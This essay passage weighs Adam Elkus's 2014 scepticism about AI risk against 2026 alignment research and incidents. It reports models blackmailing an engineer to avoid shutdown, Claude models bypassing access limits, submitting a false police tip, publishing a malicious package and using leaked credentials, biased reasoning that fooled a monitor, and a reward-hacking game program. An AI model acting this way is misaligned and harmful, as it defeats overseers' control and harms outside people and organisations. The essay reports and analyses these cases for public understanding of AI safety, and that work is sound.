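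Matt Scherer, who wrote the blog Law and AI, was more even-handed in *Too smart for our own good?*, which the Future of Life Institute also carried. He agreed that Elkus had set up straw men, but thought Elkus had "inadvertently" made some good points. Scherer wrote that the academics, technology companies and lawyers interested in AI safety mostly attended separate conferences, and that even together they would not be a fair sample of humanity. He noted that religious people in particular were largely absent. He also thought Elkus and Russell disagreed less than Elkus supposed, because Russell had often said that a machine must both understand human values and "care" about them.

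### Teaching values to Claude

Researchers can now test part of this dispute on working systems. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, and that some blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the written reasoning of a model that did this. The model noted that using the engineer's affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", and then went ahead. It understood the relevant value well enough but lacked Scherer's second requirement.

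The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of their test scenarios, on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted very similar temptations. The rate fell only to 15%. When they used transcripts in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%.

Training on transcripts in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, so that the AI itself is never tempted, worked better still. About 3 million tokens of these transcripts (a token is a word or a piece of one) did as much good as 85 million tokens of transcripts that closely resembled the test, and brought misbehaviour close to zero. The model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. This counts against the title of Elkus's essay, because the model had learned something about values that it could apply in a situation unlike those it was trained on.

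The same experiments support Elkus's worry that a machine learning from human culture would pick up bad lessons. Kutasov and colleagues think the bad behaviour came largely from the model's initial training text. That text probably included many science fiction stories about badly behaved machines, and the model fell back on them when it faced an unfamiliar dilemma. To correct this, the researchers generated new stories about admirable AIs and combined them with documents about Claude's "constitution", Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. In one experiment, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

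How far such teaching carries over is still uncertain. OpenAI tested one of its own models in realistic chats and tasks, and found that training on documents about well-behaved AI gave roughly the same results as training on documents about badly behaved AI. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* presents these as early negative results and leaves open whether other versions would work. Lindsey (2026), of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Meanwhile, Claude and other systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

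Elkus had written that the problem would be "very easy" if it were only a matter of engineering. The experiments suggest he badly underestimated how hard the engineering is. Even Kutasov and colleagues, who had the most success, say that aligning superintelligent models remains unsolved and that their tests can't rule out dangerous behaviour in other situations.

### Who chooses the values

None of these experiments helps show whether Anthropic chose the right values. They mostly test for blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes, which both Trump and Sanders supporters would condemn. For cases like these, it seems reasonable for Russell to hope that a machine could learn the basics before people settle their political differences. Elkus was asking about cases where people disagree, and about who has the "social, political, and economic power" to make a machine obey them.

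For Claude, that power lies mainly with Anthropic. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe *Claude's Constitution* as a detailed account of "Anthropic's intentions" for the model's values. They thank outside reviewers and list several Claude models among the authors. Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, points out that the constitution makes the company's "legitimate decision-making processes" the final authority. The constitution ranks Anthropic first, then the businesses that use Claude in their products, then ordinary users.

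In the advice experiment, Claude rewrote each training answer to fit the constitution as closely as possible. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that step, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. Whoever writes the constitution therefore has real influence over how the model acts. Better training methods will increase that influence, but they won't make the choice of author any fairer.

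## How do the 2014 claims stand in 2026?

Elkus's remark about science fiction has aged badly, because AI has advanced further than he thought likely in 2014 and Claude has broken into real companies' systems during tests. His prediction about the public is harder to judge, because the surveys and experiments measure something slightly different from what he predicted.

### AI's record of disappointment

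Elkus based his doubts on AI's "unfortunate history of failing to live up to expectations" (quoted from the text on Subrealism). They were reasonable in 2014, when Go programs still played at an amateur level. In March 2016, Google's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. AI can now also work alone on long technical tasks. In cybersecurity exercises that Anthropic (2026) investigated in September, Claude models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run without human intervention.

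AI has also begun to speed up its own development. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, studied research at Anthropic this autumn. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises its findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the speed-up, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

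In 2014 a MetaFilter commenter expected any self-adjusting program to get stuck long before it became superintelligent. That hasn't happened yet, but a doubling is far from the runaway process in Hawking's op-ed. According to a list of complaints about Anthropic that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks, which would leave people leading most of them.

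The effects on the economy have been much less dramatic. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, attributes this to the slow spread of new technology. After a model gains an ability, companies still have to build products around it, change how their staff work and deal with regulation. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan noted that the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about AI's dangers, agreed with them about jobs. Growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had looked easy to automate. Most of the upheaval that Elkus's experts expected has not happened, though it still could.

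Kapoor, Narayanan and three co-authors also show why people should still check impressive announcements. Google said that month that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. The prompt turned out to be "many thousands of lines" long. Google released neither the prompt nor the code, so outsiders couldn't tell how much the agents had copied from the simple operating systems students post online. Even so, the five authors counted the experiment as more evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

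### Loss of control

Nothing like Skynet's war on humanity has happened. AI systems have, however, repeatedly got round restrictions that people placed on them.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

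IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote to a police department about a homicide. The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to remember someone matching the description. The tip was false, and the model left the name and contact fields blank. Anthropic judged that the actions it had found had "minimal real-world impact". Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

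The incidents Anthropic had examined a month earlier were worse. In all four, an outside partner had built a cybersecurity exercise in which Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository most Python software is installed from, and needed an account to do so. It tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

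Throughout this, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first took this at face value, then tested it by rerunning the model from various points with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, which saw the same outputs without the task's history, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way that let it continue. When Anthropic ran one of its new monitoring systems on the transcript, the same reasoning fooled that system too.

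Other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, because the company had the same name as the fictional target. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised its surroundings were real, but carried on in most reruns.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of a UK AI Security Institute test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, so a configuration mistake can't explain every such incident.

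In its September investigation, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between copies of Claude and no attempt to hide evidence. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards and had been instructed to attack something. So the incidents don't support the idea of a machine that hates people. They look more like Bostrom's paperclip machine on a very small scale, a worry Elkus did not address when he dismissed Skynet.

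How much damage such a program could do is a separate question. Anthropic's August risk report raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as a blogger noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They also questioned the report's methods, as Mowshowitz noted that month.

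METR had reached a similar view in May after studying four AI companies. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), the group found that models could start "minimal rogue deployments", in which they would pursue their own goals, such as acquiring more computing power. But the models were "comically bad" at key parts of the process, so they couldn't yet do meaningful damage.

This reassurance will weaken as the models improve, and they are improving quickly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-driven research.

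METR's independence is open to question. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and share a building with some of them. Such ties would tend to make METR too lenient toward Anthropic, which is a reason to give its criticisms more weight than its reassurances.

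Kapoor and Narayanan offer a better version of Elkus's scepticism than he did. In their original essay, from April 2025, they answered the paperclip argument by looking at how organisations adopt technology. They argued that a system has to do well at less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones, and that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail at that earlier stage. This is a good reply to stories in which nobody notices a machine's faults until it runs the world, but the 2026 incidents weaken it. Anthropic admits that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", and Mythos 5 broke into systems that nobody had decided to trust it with.

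Their May 2026 essay is about people who misuse AI. They accept that attackers don't have to wait for slow organisations, so the slowness that explains the calm labour market doesn't protect against misuse. They want governments to invest in resilience, meaning many separate defences across society, before considering restrictions on what companies may release. They argue that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons was possible because enriched uranium is hard to get, whereas AI has no such bottleneck and rivals can match the leading models within months.

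Many of the same defences would help against a model that attacks systems unprompted. They would help much less against a superintelligence, which by definition would be better than the defenders at finding gaps. Kapoor and Narayanan describe AI as a transformative but normal technology and "not superintelligence", so they and Bostrom mostly disagree about what kind of machine is coming.

Nobody can yet measure the risk well enough to settle this. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says "nascent" is a generous description of the science of loss of control. Researchers have no agreed way to test whether a more powerful system would try to seize control, and companies may be training their models to do well on the tests that exist. In 2014 Elkus could treat the danger as fiction without giving evidence. Sceptics now have to explain away particular incidents, although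 inferring the danger from those incidents still requires extrapolation.

### Fear, use and understanding

The fear that Elkus predicted has not kept people away from AI. Its use at work has grown, and hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots such as ChatGPT. The warnings did not deter investors either. Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, written soon after Musk's $10 million donation, counted as many as 170 start-ups working on AI.

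But use is a poor measure of human autonomy in Elkus's sense, because it doesn't require understanding. Someone may use a chatbot every morning because a manager insists on it. In a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey, only 30% of US adults recognised all six everyday uses of AI that Pew described. The survey is old by the standards of AI, and it doesn't show why people did badly.

Fear of AI has grown. Pew found that 37% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, and 50% in 2025. Most of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, long after Musk's speech at MIT and just after ChatGPT's release. People were trying the new chatbots, reading about lost jobs and hearing new warnings of extinction at the same time, so a survey can't separate these causes.

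In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three experiments with 10,800 participants in all. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms to society, or emphasised its benefits, and then asked about their concerns. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but not less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. Participants worried much more about these immediate harms than about catastrophe in every case.

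So Elkus was right that such messages can frighten people. If alarm left people too dazed to think about the machines they use, we would expect it to crowd out attention to ordinary problems with technology, but the experiments give no sign of this. They don't settle his prediction, because reading a few headlines is a much weaker experience than hearing about killer machines for years. Hoes and Gilardi also measured worry but did not ask whether people had become less confident about making their own decisions.

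Alarm has also prompted some people to act. On 30 September 2026 a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Chris Painter, METR's president, told the senators that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems" (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). This is close to what Elkus wanted from public figures, though the hearing's title is closer to what he complained about. The hearing came about because of real incidents, so it is weak evidence that imagery alone moves politicians.

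Frightening stories about AI may have done some harm that Elkus didn't foresee. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traces Claude's blackmail to such stories. If Anthropic is right, there is better evidence that Skynet stories made an AI behave badly than that they made the public helpless.

### Warnings from the builders

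Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and started another AI company, xAI, in 2023, contrary to Elkus's charge that he was abandoning the science. His career since 2014 fits his own story about the man with the pentagram better than Elkus's story about the village elder.

Many others who build AI have also warned about it. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues called 2023 and 2024 "banner years" for technopanics about AI. These critics could dispute the signatories' judgement, but could hardly call them ignorant of the technology.

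Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark comes closest to the language that annoyed Elkus. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech he gave in Berkeley and published that October, begins with a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light, and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, Clark says, people turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

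Clark has technical reasons for talking this way. He describes the systems as grown more than made, because developers set up the conditions and training produces the model, and he says nobody fully understands them. He gives the example of a program that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing game. Instead of finishing the race, the program kept circling back to the same barrel, crashing into walls and catching fire each time, because this earned a higher score. Clark sees the same problem in a language model that learns from an imperfect measure of helpfulness. He also cites Anthropic's own tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed a jump in signs that the model was aware of its situation.

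When Clark calls AI mysterious, he is reporting from inside the laboratory on what its researchers can't explain, which answers Elkus's charge of ignorance. The Mythos 5 investigation supports him, since Anthropic looked for a single root cause of the biased reasoning and didn't find one. But "creature" suggests much more than that. Clark says that nothing in his argument depends on whether AI is really self-aware, yet in the speech he calls the systems "increasingly self-aware" and says they will "surely" come to think about how they want to be designed. A listener who can't tell the evidence from the fairy tale is in much the position that Elkus described.

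Clark does try to give that listener something to do. He recalls a relative by marriage, a schoolteacher, who dreamed of being stuck in traffic behind a robot car, screaming and unable to do anything. Elkus had worried about the people who would ride in such cars while others built them. Clark thinks the public should make demands of companies like his, for example by forcing them to share economic data or publish details about misaligned systems. He also thinks experts should spend "a bit less time" explaining the specifics and more time listening to what people fear. Elkus wanted people to gain control by understanding technology, whereas Clark's approach might get them better rules without that understanding.

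The companies that build AI also have an interest in how people see their products, since warning that a system is dangerously powerful also promotes it as powerful. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Two months later, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

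Amodei defends this as a "race to the top", in which a careful company can raise industry standards only if it stays at the front. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei lists costly decisions Anthropic made for safety, including strong biological safeguards and support for California's AI law. Cotra notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have also both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. These steps make it harder to dismiss the warnings as marketing, but the companies still choose how far to act on the warnings.

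On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Those warnings are much like the one Musk gave at MIT, and his company is one of the defendants.

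The people behind the lawsuit are active, but they are professional campaigners, and Elkus was worried about ordinary people, such as customers at the Genius Bar. Their case also relies on statements by the technologists they are suing, whose fears they can quote but can't check for themselves.
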